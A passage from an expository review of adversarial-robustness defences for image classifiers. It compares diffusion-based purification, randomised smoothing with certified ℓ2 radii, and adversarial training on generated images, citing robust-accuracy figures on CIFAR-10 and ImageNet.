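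Those last two results would match or beat those of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that *Auto-ART* lists. But the method's own designers obtained them on only 128 images, and DiffPure lost about a third of its reported robustness when others tested it. The main results are also for CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence about ImageNet.

Evaluation practice has improved. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and 200 steps of PGD, averaged over 20 purifications, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. But its comparison with adversarial training uses AutoAttack, which could favour the purifier.

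Speed also remains a problem. DiffPure's running time grows with the noise level, and Nie and colleagues considered it too slow for real-time use. Taking a majority vote multiplies the running time further.

### Certified accuracy from noise

Randomised smoothing uses a denoiser in a way that does not depend on whether an attacker can fool it. The system makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Suppose the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half. No ℓ2 change smaller than

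R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A change of length r shifts the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, for example, R is about 0.51.

In practice one estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. It applies to any classifier and any attack within the radius. But ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so p would usually be too low to give a useful radius. A diffusion model can raise p by cleaning each noisy copy before classification. If the denoiser works badly, the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

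Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Unlike the figures for DiffPure, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

However, the certified changes are much smaller than those an ℓ∞ attack can make. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about 12 times the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 6.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the full pixel range, even if 99.9% of the classifier's votes went to one class. That much noise would leave hardly anything of the photograph. Kassis and colleagues also object that certification needs thousands of samples per image and that people may not notice some changes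 outside the certified radius.

### Generated images for adversarial training

A generative model can also supply extra images for adversarial training. The finished system then contains only the classifier, without a purifier that an attacker could manipulate or a denoising step that would slow it down.

Gowal and colleagues used this approach in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). According to Nie and colleagues, diffusion models worked best among the generators Gowal's group tried. In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, the resulting WideResNet-28-10 had 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 62.76% for an earlier classifier of the same design trained with additional real images. Generated images were therefore about as useful as extra real ones, although differences in the training methods may account for part of the result. Under PGD, the classifier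 trained on generated images had 66.01% accuracy, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.69% without any extra real photographs. Generated images may not help as much on ImageNet, which has far more variety to cover.

Adversarial training outperforms purification on ImageNet even without generated data. At 4/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 in Nie and colleagues' comparison has a robust accuracy of 37.89%, while DiffPure has 22% under Du and colleagues' attack. For WideResNet-50-2, the figures are 39.25% for adversarial training and 30–34% for DiffPure, depending on whether it is scored by majority or average. The test sets differ, so small gaps mean little, but larger adversarially trained models are much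 further ahead. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), Liu, Dong and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 59.56% at the same budget and a clean accuracy of 78.92% for a large Swin transformer.
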